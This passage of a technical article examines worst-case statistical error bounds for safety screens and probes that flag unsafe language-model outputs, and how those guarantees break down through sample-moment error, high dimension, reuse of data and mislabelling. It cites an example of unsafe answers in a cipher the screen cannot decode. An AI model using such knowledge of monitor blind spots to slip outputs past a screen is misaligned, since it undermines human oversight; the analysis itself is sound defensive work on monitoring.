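and the maximum is the κ for the unsafe class. This is a ratio of a concave function to a convex one, and Huang and colleagues use a known result that any local maximum of such a ratio is the global one.

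The version in the paper's title minimises the average of the two worst-case error rates, weighted by how common each class is, instead of fixing either limit. The algorithm tries a limit for one class, solves the biased problem for the other, computes the weighted average, and repeats with a better limit. This outer search can stop at a local optimum, but the curves for the paper's six data sets were regular enough for it to work.

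The weighting makes this version a poor choice for rare classes. If 1 in 10 outputs in the example is unsafe, the threshold rises to about 7.1, where false positives are at most 1.9% but misses can reach 14.3%. If only 1 in 10,000 is unsafe, Isii and Taga's result implies that the best rule never flags anything.

### Fixing both limits in advance

Saketha Nath and Bhattacharyya (2007), in *Maximum Margin Classifiers with Specified False Positive and False Negative Error Rates*, describe a method that lets the user choose both limits. Usually many classifiers meet both, like the thresholds between 4.36 and 6. The method picks one using an idea from the support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap, or margin, between the boundary and the training examples on either side.

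Maldonado, Carrasco and López (2019), in *Regularized minimax probability machine*, write the program out in full. In the notation used here, it minimises ½‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, subject to

- t − θᵀμ₀ ≥ 1 + κ(e₀) √(θᵀΣ₀θ)
- θᵀμ₁ − t ≥ 1 + κ(e₁) √(θᵀΣ₁θ)

These are the earlier cone conditions with a 1 added. The 1 sets aside a strip on each side of the boundary, one unit wide on the scale of the weighted sum. The two strips together are 2/‖θ‖ wide in ordinary distance, so the shortest θ gives the widest strips.

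The program can also be described geometrically, using an ellipsoid for each class. Each ellipsoid contains all points whose Mahalanobis distance from the class mean is at most κ for that class. The largest value of θᵀx on the safe ellipsoid is θᵀμ₀ + κ(e₀)√(θᵀΣ₀θ), so a boundary meets the false positive limit exactly when the safe ellipsoid doesn't cross it. The same is true of the unsafe ellipsoid and the limit on misses. The program therefore finds the widest flat strip between the two ellipsoids. The strip's width is the shortest distance between them, and the boundary bisects the shortest line segment between them at a right angle. Saketha Nath and Bhattacharyya solve this form of the problem with an iterative algorithm that finds the distance between the ellipsoids.

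In the example, the ellipsoids are intervals, from −4.36 to 4.36 and from 6 to 18. The gap between them is 1.64 wide, with its midpoint at 5.18. The table shows the threshold for each design.

| Design | Threshold | Worst-case false positive rate | Worst-case false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax probability machine | 4.00 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| False positives fixed at 5%, misses minimised | 4.36 | 5.0% | 6.4% |
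| Smallest average, classes equally common | 4.69 | 4.3% | 7.0% |
| Limits of 5% and 10%, widest margin | 5.18 | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| Smallest average, 1 in 10 unsafe | 7.1 | 1.9% | 14.3% |

The ellipsoids do not necessarily contain most of each class. The average squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean equals the number of measurements, so with 100 measurements a typical output is at a Mahalanobis distance of about 10 from its class mean. Nearly every output can then lie outside an ellipsoid of radius 4.36. The guarantee still holds because it concerns only how far outputs lie in the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

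*A Unified Robust Classification Model* (Takeda, Mitsugi and Kanamori, 2012) describes the minimax probability machine as growing both ellipsoids at the same rate until they touch. The biased version instead holds one ellipsoid fixed and grows the other. In an example from Huang and colleagues, growing both gives a radius of 2.77, an error limit of 11.5% for each class. Holding one at 1.28 (a limit of 38%) lets the other grow to 5.35 (a limit of 3.4%).

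The margin is meant to make the solution more stable when the data are limited. It doesn't contribute to the guarantee, because the boundary has to meet both error limits anyway. The margin is measured in ordinary distance, so changing the units of one measurement can change which boundary the program picks.

Maldonado and colleagues consider it a drawback that the user has to specify the limits, either arbitrarily or by tuning them on validation data. A limit tuned for accuracy is no longer a requirement set by the operator, although the bound still applies if the moments are exact. In their own design, the limits e₀ and e₁ are variables in the optimisation, which minimises ½‖θ‖² + C₀e₀ + C₁e₁. The user sets the weights C₀ and C₁, and the resulting limits can be too high for the intended use.

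### When no boundary meets both limits

If the two ellipsoids overlap, no linear boundary can meet both limits for all distributions with the given moments. (If they only touch, one boundary still meets both limits, but there is no room for a margin.) For a single score, a solution with a margin exists only if

κ(e₀)σ₀ + κ(e₁)σ₁ < μ₁ − μ₀.

In the example, tightening the limit on misses from 10% to 5% makes the problem unsolvable, because the means would have to be at least 4.36 + 8.72 = 13.08 apart, and they are only 12 apart.

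If the program reports no solution, then for every linear boundary, some distribution with the given moments breaks one of the limits. The real distributions may have much lower error rates. For example, if the two classes in the example were normally distributed, a threshold of 4 would give an error rate of about 0.003% for each class, yet the program reports no solution for limits of 5%.

The program can have no solution even when the two classes are perfectly separated. Suppose safe scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and unsafe scores evenly between 1.5 and 2.5. Any threshold between 1 and 1.5 makes no errors. But S is 2.6, so the smallest limit that the program can guarantee for both classes is 12.9%, and it has no solution if an operator asks for 10%.

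If every linear classifier breaks one of the limits, the program can't find a solution, provided that the moments are correct. But an operator who gets no solution can't tell whether the classes overlap too much or the bound is too cautious. Testing an ordinary linear classifier on held-out examples would help to distinguish the two. A classifier with a curved boundary or better measurements might also meet the limits when this program fails.

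The operator can also relax one of the limits, using the biased version to find out by how much. With false positives at 5%, the limit on misses has to be at least 6.4%. Alternatively, the operator can make a stronger assumption about the distributions, which shortens the required distance between the means. With limits of 1% for both classes, the means in the example would have to be 29.8 apart for arbitrary distributions, 19.8 for single-peaked ones and 9.1 for sub-Gaussian ones. They are 12 apart, so only the sub-Gaussian assumption gives a solution. With several measurements, the assumption has to hold for the weighted sum that the program chooses, so in practice the operator has to assume it for every possible set of weights.

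Takeda and colleagues extend the margin idea to overlapping ellipsoids. Their program finds the smallest shift that would separate the ellipsoids and uses the direction of that shift for the weights. The problem is no longer convex, so they use a local search. The resulting classifier may be good, but no classifier can guarantee the original limits when the ellipsoids overlap.

### Stated limits and observed errors

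Lanckriet and colleagues tested the minimax probability machine on five standard data sets. They split each set at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and averaged the results over 50 such splits. With linear boundaries, the observed error was below the stated limit on every data set. The limit was 15.6% and the error 2.8% for breast cancer, 37.6% and 24.9% for sonar echoes, and 68.8% and 26.2% for diabetes.

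These figures compare a limit for each class with the overall error, so they could miss a class that exceeded its limit. Huang and colleagues used the same kind of splits on six data sets, checked the classes separately, and found that each class's observed error stayed below its limit. The table gives their results for linear boundaries, converted from accuracies to error rates. "Unequal" is their version that minimises the weighted average of the two worst-case rates.

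| Data set | Minimax: limit for both classes (%) | Minimax: observed (%) | Unequal: limits for the two classes (%) | Unequal: weighted average of limits (%) | Unequal: observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm (artificial) | 19.9 | 2.1 | 19.7 and 20.1 | 19.9 | 2.1 |
| Breast cancer | 15.6 | 3.0 | 22.2 and 8.6 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| Ionosphere | 36.6 | 15.2 | 4.1 and 63.5 | 25.5 | 11.5 |
| Pima diabetes | 68.0 | 23.9 | 99.1 and 37.1 | 58.7 | 23.2 |
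| Heart disease | 45.1 | 16.8 | 56.4 and 33.5 | 43.7 | 15.8 |
| Vote | 16.2 | 5.2 | 17.4 and 15.4 | 16.1 | 5.1 |

The error rates stayed within the limits, but the limits were far too high to be useful for screening. The minimax limits were 2.4 to 9.5 times the observed error, and none of these linear classifiers could guarantee an error rate below 15% for both classes.

On Twonorm, the minimax limit is much higher than the observed error because it must hold for every distribution with the same moments. The limit is 19.9%, which corresponds to κ = 2.01. Twonorm's classes are normal by construction, and a normal distribution has only 2.2% of its values more than 2.01 standard deviations from the mean in a given direction. This is almost exactly the observed error, which suggests that the moments describe these classes well.

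The algorithm's guarantee on the diabetes data is worse than that of a rule that always predicts the larger class. The weighted average of the algorithm's error limits is 58.7%. The figures imply that the smaller class makes up about 35% of the examples, so always predicting the larger class is wrong about 35% of the time, whatever the distributions look like. The algorithm didn't produce this rule because its formulation keeps the boundary between the two class means.

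Huang and colleagues tested the biased version on the heart disease data by gradually tightening the limit for healthy patients. Observed errors stayed within the limits for both groups throughout. With a linear boundary, the limit for healthy patients couldn't go below about 10%, because at that point the boundary reached the mean of the sick patients, which left no guarantee for them.

Knowing more about the distributions than their first two moments could tighten the limits. However, Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Popescu and Bertsimas that finding the best bound from third or higher moments is NP-hard when there are several measurements, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

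Anyone who wants low error rates but doesn't need a guarantee can skip the bound. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2007) trained support vector machines to minimise the larger of the false alarm and miss rates, which they estimated from data. Giving the two classes different weights during training worked significantly better than training normally and then moving the threshold. The size of the improvement depended mainly on how accurately they estimated the error rates.

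### Curved boundaries and kernels

All three designs can produce curved boundaries. The standard method maps each output x to a longer list of features φ(x) and draws a flat boundary in that feature space, which corresponds to a curved one in the original measurements. The list can be infinitely long, but the program never has to compute it. The program uses only the products φ(u)ᵀφ(v), which a function called a kernel computes directly from u and v. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖u − v‖²/σ), is 1 when u and v are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The user chooses the width σ.

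The method works because the best weights are always a combination of the training examples' features. Adding any other component to the weights would leave the class means and variances of the training examples unchanged. The program therefore has one unknown coefficient per training example instead of one per feature.

Cantelli's inequality also holds in the feature space, but it needs the true mean and variance of the weighted sum there, and the program can only estimate these from the training examples. With a Gaussian kernel, if no two training examples are identical, some set of weights gives every safe training example a score of exactly 0 and every unsafe one exactly 1. Both sample variances are then zero, κ is infinite and the stated limit is 0%, regardless of how the classifier does on new outputs. Implementations avoid this by adding a constant to the variances or restricting the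 weights, so the stated limit depends partly on the constant or restriction chosen.

A table in *Sparse Greedy Minimax Probability Machine Classification* (Strohmann, Belitski and colleagues, 2003) lists error rates for the kernel classifier from *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) alongside the kernel error rates from the 2001 paper.

| Data set | 2001: stated limit (%) | 2001: observed (%) | 2002: stated limit (%) | 2002: observed (%) |
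|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 16.4 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Breast cancer | 7.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| Ionosphere | 10.1 | 7.0 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
| Pima diabetes | 67.0 | 25.4 | 67.5 | 23.8 |
| Sonar | 12.9 | 10.2 | 0.1 | 12.5 |

On the sonar data, the 2002 classifier had a stated limit of 0.1% but an observed error of 12.5%. It was trained on 187 examples and had a coefficient for each. Its error was close to that of the 2001 version, so only the limit was wrong, and nothing in the training data would have revealed this. The other limits held, so a few successful tests on other data are not good evidence that a kernel limit is sound.

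Strohmann and colleagues propose adding kernel functions one at a time. At each step, their algorithm tries a few randomly chosen training examples and keeps the one that most improves the stated limit. On the sonar data, it used 80 functions and gave a limit of 21.5%, while the observed error was 13.6%. Using fewer functions leaves less room to fit the training examples. But because the algorithm chooses the functions that give the best limit on those same examples, the limit will tend to become too optimistic as the number of attempts grows.

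### A narrower ambiguity set

The most direct way to reduce the caution is to remove unrealistic distributions from the ambiguity set, as Li and colleagues do in their 2025 support vector machine. They use one chance constraint per class, as Saketha Nath and Bhattacharyya did, and call the result "globalized" because it concerns the whole population of each class. Many earlier robust support vector machines instead have one constraint per training example, to allow for noise in its measurements. Those constraints don't limit a class's error rate, and their number grows with the data.

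The ambiguity set has three main conditions. Two allow for estimation error by letting the mean and covariance vary within a confidence region around the sample values. The third limits the average distance between a random output and the nearest core set, which is a small region that the user places near the likely boundary. This excludes distributions with a lot of probability far from all the core sets. The resulting set can be smaller than one based on moments alone, but the guarantee also depends on whether the real data satisfy the third condition.

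With this ambiguity set, the constraints no longer reduce to simple cone conditions. Li and colleagues show that, for common choices of core sets and distances, the problem becomes a semidefinite program, in which certain matrices built from the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. Their proof assumes that every core set contains the sample mean of its class. A core set near the boundary must therefore extend to that mean, which makes it less specific than the idea suggests.

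One model feature that weakens the error limit is a slack variable for each class, which lets the program relax a constraint in exchange for a penalty. The program can then return a classifier even when the limits are impossible to meet. A class's error limit still holds if its slack is at most 1, but above 1 there is no limit on its misclassifications. A user therefore has to check the slack values before relying on the classifier.

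The other is an approximation for large problems, which are slow to solve exactly. It keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. Every distribution that varies only in those directions is also in the original ambiguity set, so the approximate constraint checks fewer cases and can accept a classifier that the full constraint would reject.

### Assuming normal data

Other recent work drops the worst-case guarantee and assumes that each class is normally distributed. *Bayes-optimal minimax probability machines* (Maldonado, López and colleagues, 2026) develops normal versions of several designs, including the one with two fixed limits. The cone conditions keep their form, but the required distance at a 5% error limit falls from 4.36 standard deviations to 1.64. The ellipsoids shrink, so many more pairs of limits have a solution.

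In their comparison, the normal versions performed best in 71% of cases, mostly on data sets with 1,000 examples or more. The normal version of the two-limit design had the best average rank, 2.32 among 10 classifiers. For that design and two others, including the one Huang and colleagues introduced, the normal version beat the worst-case version in 90% of cases. These results concern predictive performance, and a boundary can classify well on average even if the stated error limits are wrong.

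The error limits depend on the assumed class distributions much more than the boundary does. In the worked example, any threshold from 1.64 to 9.44 would meet both limits if the classes were normal. At 1.64, the false positive rate is 5% if safe scores are normal, but up to 27% for other distributions with the same mean and variance.

Huang and colleagues argue for assuming normality when there are many measurements, because a weighted sum of many independent quantities is approximately normal, under mild conditions, even if the individual quantities aren't. But measurements of the same output are rarely independent. If chemistry homework shifts hundreds of them at once, the weighted sum keeps a second peak no matter how many measurements there are. The approximation is also usually worst in the tails, where a screen's errors occur.

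The error can exceed the stated limit even when the data are normally distributed. Huang and colleagues generated two normal classes in two dimensions and trained the normal version of the minimax probability machine on 10 examples from each. The stated limit was 0.9%, but the observed error was 7.0%. With the true means and covariances, the best limit would have been 1.4%, so the classes looked easier to separate in the training examples than they were.

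## Why means and covariances estimated from samples weaken the guarantee

Suppose 99.9% of a product's unsafe outputs score close to 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The other 0.1% are answers written in a cipher the screen can't decode, and they all score 0.1. The screen flags every output that scores 0.5 or higher, so it misses the ciphered answers and its false negative rate is 0.1%.

The operator doesn't know about the cipher and estimates the mean and variance from 1,000 unsafe examples. There is about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) that none of them is ciphered. In that case, the threshold appears to lie 40 standard deviations below the mean, and the moment bound gives a limit of 0.06%, which is too low. The true standard deviation is 0.027, because the few distant scores add a lot to the variance, so the threshold is 14.7 standard deviations below the mean and the correct limit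 is 0.46%.

The sample variance is right on average only because its overestimates and underestimates balance. About 37% of samples contain no ciphered answer and give a variance seven times too small. Another 37% contain exactly one and give about the right variance, and the remaining 26% contain more than one and give a variance that is too large.

The derivation of the bound treats the means and covariances as known. Strohmann and colleagues say the minimax probability machine assumes only that good estimates of them exist, but whether an estimate is good depends on scores that may not be in the sample.

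### What no correction can avoid

No formula can fully restore the guarantee. A method might give a limit below 0.1% whenever the sample looks like the clean one above. If the cipher cluster exists, a sample of n examples contains none of it with probability 0.999ⁿ, and the limit is then wrong. To be wrong at most 5% of the time, the method needs at least 2,995 examples. In general, a limit of e with 95% confidence requires about 3/e examples of the class, the same number an operator needs when counting errors and finding none. A formula that turns moments into a limit doesn't reduce that number unless the operator also makes an assumption that rules out the cluster.

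The problem is worse for scores that can be any size. Suppose one output in a million has a score a million standard deviations from the rest. It multiplies the variance by about a million, yet a sample of 1,000 misses it 99.9% of the time. So a sample can't give an upper limit on the variance without an assumption about the range of the scores or how quickly their tails thin out. All the corrections below need such an assumption, either explicitly or through a number that the user supplies. "Distribution-free" then means that the distribution can have any shape that satisfies the assumption.

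### Making room for error in the moments

The first correction came from the designers of the minimax probability machine. Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and Jordan, in *Robust Novelty Detection with Single-Class MPM* (2002), replace each estimated mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ with a region that is supposed to contain the true values:

- (μ − μ̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − μ̂) ≤ ν²
- ‖Σ − Σ̂‖ ≤ ρ

The first condition lets the true mean lie up to ν standard deviations from the estimate in any direction. In the second, the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The error limit must now hold for every distribution whose mean and covariance lie in the region.

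The worst case is easy to work out for a weighted sum θᵀx. Moving the mean towards the threshold shifts the sum by at most ν standard deviations. Changing the covariance raises the variance of the sum by at most ρ‖θ‖², and adding ρ to every diagonal entry of Σ̂ has exactly this effect. The condition on the safe class becomes

t − θᵀμ̂₀ ≥ (κ(e₀) + ν) √( θᵀ(Σ̂₀ + ρI)θ ),

where I is the identity matrix. For the minimax probability machine, this means solving the original problem with the enlarged covariances and then subtracting ν from the resulting κ. The limit on each error rate is 1/(1 + (κ − ν)²), or 100% if ν is larger than κ.

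Uncertainty about the mean weakens the stated limit but doesn't move the boundary. In an example from *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems* (El Ghaoui, 2002), κ is 2.87 and ν is 1.87, so the certified distance shrinks to 1 and the limit rises from 10.8% to 50%. Uncertainty about the covariance also moves the boundary, because the added ρ makes the classifier rely less on directions in which the sample happens to vary very little.

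The correction is sound if the region contains the true moments, but the derivation doesn't determine how large ν and ρ have to be. El Ghaoui notes that the shape of the region comes from estimation with normally distributed data. In their experiments, Lanckriet and colleagues set ν to zero and tuned ρ by cross-validation, which finds a value that classifies well but doesn't necessarily make the region large enough to contain the true covariance.

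Those experiments used a one-class version of the method, which learns a region that should contain at least a chosen share of one class and rejects whatever falls outside. A screen trained only on safe outputs would similarly flag anything unfamiliar. The researchers trained the method on 80% of a class, tested it on the rest and averaged the results over 30 random splits. On three of the four data sets, the average share of the class that the rule wrongly rejected stayed below the stated limit. On the sonar data, it exceeded the limit. For one of the two sonar classes, a rule with a 10% limit rejected 37.4%, and one with a 1% limit rejected 5.7%. To cover these results, ν would have had to be at least 1.7 in the first case and 5.9 in the second, and nobody could have determined those values from the training data.

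Lanckriet and colleagues used uncorrected estimates in their two-class work because the errors in the two classes seemed to cancel. Such cancellation would help keep the boundary in the right place, but the stated limit on the error rate could still be wrong.

### Choosing the allowances from the sample size

In *High-Probability Minimax Probability Machines*, Cousins and Shawe-Taylor (2017) point out that using sample moments in place of the true ones can produce incorrect limits on the error rate. They use inequalities that hold with high probability to bound the distance between the sample moments and the true ones. The classifier then minimises the worst-case error over all moments within that distance. Each class has its own bound, in proportion to how uncertain its moments are. This suits a screen, where unsafe examples are much scarcer than safe ones. With 100,000 safe examples and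 1,000 unsafe ones, and a bound that shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the bound for the unsafe class is ten times as large. Cousins and Shawe-Taylor report that their experiments support using the correction when data are limited because it can lead to better predictors, but better predictions don't show whether the stated limits held.

Shawe-Taylor had proved an inequality of the required kind with Nello Cristianini in 2003. Suppose all the data lie within a region of radius r, meaning that no two points are more than 2r apart. With N independent examples and confidence 1 − δ, the sample mean satisfies

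‖μ̂ − μ‖ ≤ (r/√N) (2 + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

The corresponding inequality for the covariance bounds the error by (2r²/√N)(2 + √(2 ln(4/δ))). The radius r must be known in advance, because the largest value in a sample does not limit how large the next value can be.

Comden, Zamzam and Bernstein (2021), in *Data-Driven Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization*, build these inequalities into the chance constraint itself. For a score with sample mean m and sample standard deviation s, their condition on the safe class is

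t − m ≥ φr + c κ(e₀) √( s² + 2φr² ),

with φ = (2 + √(2 ln(4√N/e₀)))/√N and c = √(√N/(√N − 1)). The term φr allows for error in the mean, and 2φr² for error in the variance. As N grows, φ goes to 0 and c to 1, which leaves the original condition.

This version has no separate confidence level. Part of the error limit allows for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative, so the limit applies to the average error rate over all the samples the operator might have drawn. An unrepresentative sample can still produce a classifier whose error rate exceeds the limit.

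Comden and colleagues tested the condition on a betting problem with four correlated wagers, where the chance of missing a target return had to stay below 20%. They drew 1,000 training sets at each sample size and checked every solution on a million fresh outcomes. Some solutions based on uncorrected sample moments broke the limit until the samples held more than 200 outcomes, but none of the corrected solutions did. An older correction method earned about a third as much as theirs, even with large samples. But a 20% limit is very loose for a screen, and the number of examples needed rises steeply for stricter limits. In the cipher example, the score lies between 0 and 1, so r is 0.5. Even without the cipher and with a sample that looked perfect, certifying a miss rate of 1% at the threshold of 0.5 would take nearly 6 million unsafe examples.

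If no radius is certain to contain all the data, Comden and colleagues let the user choose a region that contains all but a share ε of it. The method discards samples outside the region and tightens the error limit from e to (e − ε)/(1 − ε). With an error limit of 1% and ε at 0.5%, the required distance grows from 9.95 to 14.1 standard deviations. The user also has to know that no more than 0.5% of outputs lie outside the region, which is about as hard as knowing the error rate.

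### The cost of many features

A probe reads thousands of activations, and the allowances grow with their number. Take 4,096 uncorrelated features that are each +1 or −1, equally often. Every feature has variance 1, and the radius is √4,096 = 64. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the inequality for the mean allows an error of

(64/100) × (2 + √(2 ln 100)) ≈ 3.2.

Any weighted sum with ‖θ‖ = 1 has a standard deviation of 1, so the estimated mean could be off by about 3 standard deviations in whatever direction the probe uses. The error bound for the covariance is much larger, at 447, so a weighted sum with variance 1 must be treated as if its variance could be 448. To guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5% after both corrections, the threshold would have to be about 96 units from the safe mean. No output can be more than 64 units away, so the screen would never flag anything.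 Reducing the covariance bound to 1 would take about 2 billion examples of each class.

Much of this comes from loose inequalities. The typical distance between the sample mean and the true mean in this example is √(4,096/10,000) = 0.64, a fifth of the bound. If the data were normal, a region with ν = 0.66 would contain the true mean with 99% confidence.

But the underlying error is real. Random matrix theory predicts that, with these numbers, some weighted sums with a true variance of 1 will have a sample variance of only about 0.13. A program that searches for small variances tends to pick those sums. If it sets the threshold at 4.36 sample standard deviations to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, the true distance is 1.57 standard deviations and the moment bound is 29%. If there are fewer examples than features, as when an operator has 4,000 unsafe outputs, some weighted sums don't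 vary at all in the sample, and the stated error limit for that class can fall to zero.

### Limits that are meant to ignore dimension

Honorio and Jaakkola (2014), in *Tight Bounds for the Expected Risk of Linear Classifiers*, present finite-sample guarantees that they describe as independent of the number of dimensions. They multiply each example's features by +1 or −1 according to its class, so that either kind of mistake occurs when the weighted sum of the features is zero or less. They then use Cantelli's inequality to bound the overall error rate, but this bound is of little use for a screen when unsafe outputs are rare.

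Their guarantee covers a classifier that draws its weights at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the training data. It compares the error limit computed from sample moments with the limit from the true ones. With m examples and confidence 1 − δ, the two differ by at most roughly

√( 18 (K − 1)(χ² + 1) / (mδ) ).

χ² measures how far Q is from a distribution fixed before seeing the data. K is an upper limit on the fourth moment of the features after they are rescaled so that every direction has the same average square.

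The formula doesn't explicitly include the number of dimensions, n, but K depends on it. After the rescaling, the average squared length of an example equals n, so the average fourth power of the length is at least n². With 4,096 features and a constant term, K is at least 16.8 million. Even if training hasn't moved Q at all, 10,000 examples at 99% confidence give an allowance of about 1,700, for an error limit that can't exceed 1.

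Assuming sub-Gaussian tails removes K, and the allowance becomes √(36(KL + ln(4e¹⁶/δ))/m) plus a smaller term. Here KL is another measure of how far Q has moved. With 10,000 examples the allowance is at least 0.28, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 8 million examples.

The sub-Gaussian assumption is also stricter than it looks. Honorio and Jaakkola list bounded variables among those that satisfy it, but their definition requires the tails to match the variable's own standard deviation. The scores in the cipher example are bounded but do not meet this requirement. Under the assumption, the miss rate at the threshold would be at most about 10⁻⁴⁷, but the true rate is 0.1%. Assuming sub-Gaussian tails in this sense amounts to assuming there is no hidden cluster.

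Honorio and Jaakkola's random classifier also differs slightly from what an operator would use. A fixed classifier that averages over the random weights has at most twice its error. Honorio and Jaakkola leave a guarantee that covers every set of weights to future research.

*Minimax risk classifiers* represent the uncertainty more simply. *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* (2022) describes how to estimate the average of each feature from training data and attach a margin of error to it. The ambiguity set contains every distribution whose averages fall within these margins, and the user can set the confidence that it includes the true one. The resulting limit again applies to the overall error. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) states that the limit holds when the true distribution is in the set.

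If each feature's average has its own error margin, the effect of dimension depends on the probe's weights. In the example with 4,096 features, a standard inequality for bounded variables gives 99% confidence that all the averages are within 0.052 of their estimates. A probe that weights ten features equally then has an error of at most 0.16 standard deviations in its mean. If it spreads its weight over all the features, the error can reach 3.3 standard deviations, about the same as before. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* reports that a subset of the features is enough to reach the lowest worst-case error, so using few features may raise that error only slightly.

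### One fixed score and fresh examples

The operator can avoid most of the estimation error due to high dimension by training the probe first, freezing it, and then estimating the mean and variance of its score on held-out examples. This works because the probe reduces the 4,096 activations to a single number.

The average of N independent scores, each with standard deviation σ, has standard deviation σ/√N. With 10,000 examples, Chebyshev's inequality therefore limits the error in the mean to 0.1σ at 99% confidence. The inequality requires only that the scores have finite variance. The table compares this limit with cases where the operator may pick the weighted sum after seeing the data, at the same sample size and confidence level.

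| Weighted sums for which the allowance holds | Assumption | Error allowed in the mean (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | Finite variance | 0.10 |
| One, fixed in advance | Sub-Gaussian | 0.03 |
| Any of 1,000 candidates | Finite variance | 3.2 |
| Any of 1,000 candidates | Sub-Gaussian | 0.05 |
| All sums of the 4,096 features | Known radius | 3.2 |

The same argument limits the relative error of the estimated variance to about √((k − 1)/(Nδ)), where k is the average fourth power of the standardised score, so an operator also needs a bound on k. For a normal distribution, k is 3 and the error is at most about 14%. For the scores with the hidden cluster, k is about 750 and the variance could be off by 270%. An operator who assumes a small k is again assuming that there is no such cluster.

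A score confined to between 0 and 1 needs no such assumption. With confidence 1 − δ, its true standard deviation exceeds the sample value by at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/(N − 1)). If 10,000 held-out unsafe examples have a mean score of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the limit on misses at a threshold of 0.5 is about 1.1%, after allowing for error in both moments at 99% confidence. This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores on that range and takes far fewer examples than Comden and colleagues' condition. However, it is much weaker than the 0.06% limit from the uncorrected moments, and if the screen missed none of the 10,000 examples, counting misses directly would give a limit of 0.05%.

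### Using the same examples twice

Fixing the score doesn't help if the operator estimates its means and variances from the same examples used to train it. Suppose 4,096 normally distributed features carry no information about safety, so the two classes have identical distributions. The false positive and false negative rates of any screen then add up to 100%. With 2,500 training examples per class, some weighted sum of the features will still have sample means more than 4 sample standard deviations apart. The minimax probability machine would find that sum or a better one, and its limit on each error rate would be at most 18%. The gap between the means would disappear on fresh examples.

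Held-out examples lose their value in the same way, only more slowly, because teams typically try many layers, smoothing rules and training runs and keep the combination that performs best on those examples. *Estimation Error Bounds for Classifiers* (Nowak and Sivanadyan, 2004) explains the problem using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured error rate is likely to be from the true one. The inequality applies to a single classifier fixed before the measurement, so choosing among several candidates requires a bound that holds for all of them at once. The usual remedy is to divide δ, the permitted chance that the bound fails, by the number of candidates.

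Choosing among many scores raises the allowance for the mean by an amount that depends on the tails, as the table shows. With 1,000 scores, the allowance rises from 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations if the scores are sub-Gaussian, and from 0.1 to 3.2 if the operator assumes only a finite variance. The allowance is smaller if the operator chooses the probe on one set of held-out examples and estimates its moments on another that nobody has looked at.

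### Wrong labels

None of these corrections deals with mislabelled examples, whose effect depends on which way the labels are wrong. Take the earlier screen with safe scores of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unsafe scores of mean 12 and standard deviation 2. If 5% of the examples labelled unsafe are really safe, the apparent mean of the unsafe class falls to 11.4 and its standard deviation rises to 3.3. To limit misses to 10%, the threshold must then be at most 1.6, rather than 6 with correct labels. That is too low to keep false positives within 5%, so the program finds no threshold that meets both limits. Labelling errors in this direction can therefore rule out a usable screen, but they don't produce a false guarantee here.

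The guarantee can fail when labellers mark unsafe outputs as safe. They are most likely to overlook harmful outputs that look harmless, and the screen probably gives these low scores too. Suppose labellers mark one unsafe output in ten as safe, and all of those score below the threshold of 4.36. The outputs labelled unsafe still have a mean score of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, so the stated limit on misses is 6.4%, but the screen misses at least 10% of unsafe outputs. The mislabelled outputs hardly affect the estimates for the safe class, because they are a tiny minority of it.

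A larger sample doesn't help when labellers fail to recognise some outputs as harmful, because those outputs will be missing from the unsafe class in every sample. The ciphered answers, by contrast, were missing from some samples by chance, and 10,000 examples would almost certainly have included a few. The risk from unrecognised outputs is greatest when the labels come from an older screen or a language model that misses the same harmful outputs as the new screen.

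An operator who can put an upper bound on the labelling error can include it in the guarantee. If labellers overlook at most a share η of unsafe outputs, and the moment bound for the rest is e, the true false negative rate is at most η + (1 − η)e, or 15.8% in this example. The operator has to determine η separately, for example by having experts check a random sample of the outputs labelled safe. When only 1 output in 10,000 is unsafe, the experts would have to read a great many to find even one that the labellers overlooked.

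## Applying the method to the outputs of language models

The moment bound applies to numbers, so a language model's text outputs must first be converted into numbers. An operator can represent each output as a long list of numbers, such as a model's activations, and use one of the programs above to choose the weights and the threshold. Alternatively, the operator can keep an existing screen and estimate the mean and variance of its score for safe and for unsafe outputs.

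No one seems to have published a test of a worst-case moment bound on language-model outputs by either route. But the published accuracy of existing screens allows a rough estimate of the bound, and the estimated bound is too large for most purposes.

### Fitting the classifier to activations

The list of numbers can be an embedding, which a separate model computes to represent the meaning of a whole text, or it can come from the activations of the model that wrote the output. That model produces new activations at every token, so the operator has to reduce them to one list per output. Two common ways are to keep only the last token's activations or to take the highest value of each activation across all tokens.

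*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared these two methods on four small chat models. The resulting probes' weights pointed about 73 degrees apart, so an operator can't estimate moments with one method and use them for a probe built with the other. Weights fitted to one version of a model also don't always work on another. Those fitted to the base version of Google's Gemma 3 detected only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the chat version at a false positive rate of 1%, while weights fitted to the chat version detected about 75%.

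This route needs far more labelled examples than there are activations, in both classes. The models in the study have between 896 and 2,048 activations per layer, and Llorente-Saguer fitted each probe to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. That was enough to find good weights, because the simplest method in the study uses only the difference between the two class means. (It stopped improving at 50 examples per class.)

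But 100 examples are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix. The minimax probability machine would give an error limit of 0%, as it can whenever there are fewer examples than activations.

Minimax risk classifiers avoid the covariance matrix, but *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* bounds the overall error, a bound that is of little use when unsafe outputs are rare.

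### Bounding the score of an existing screen

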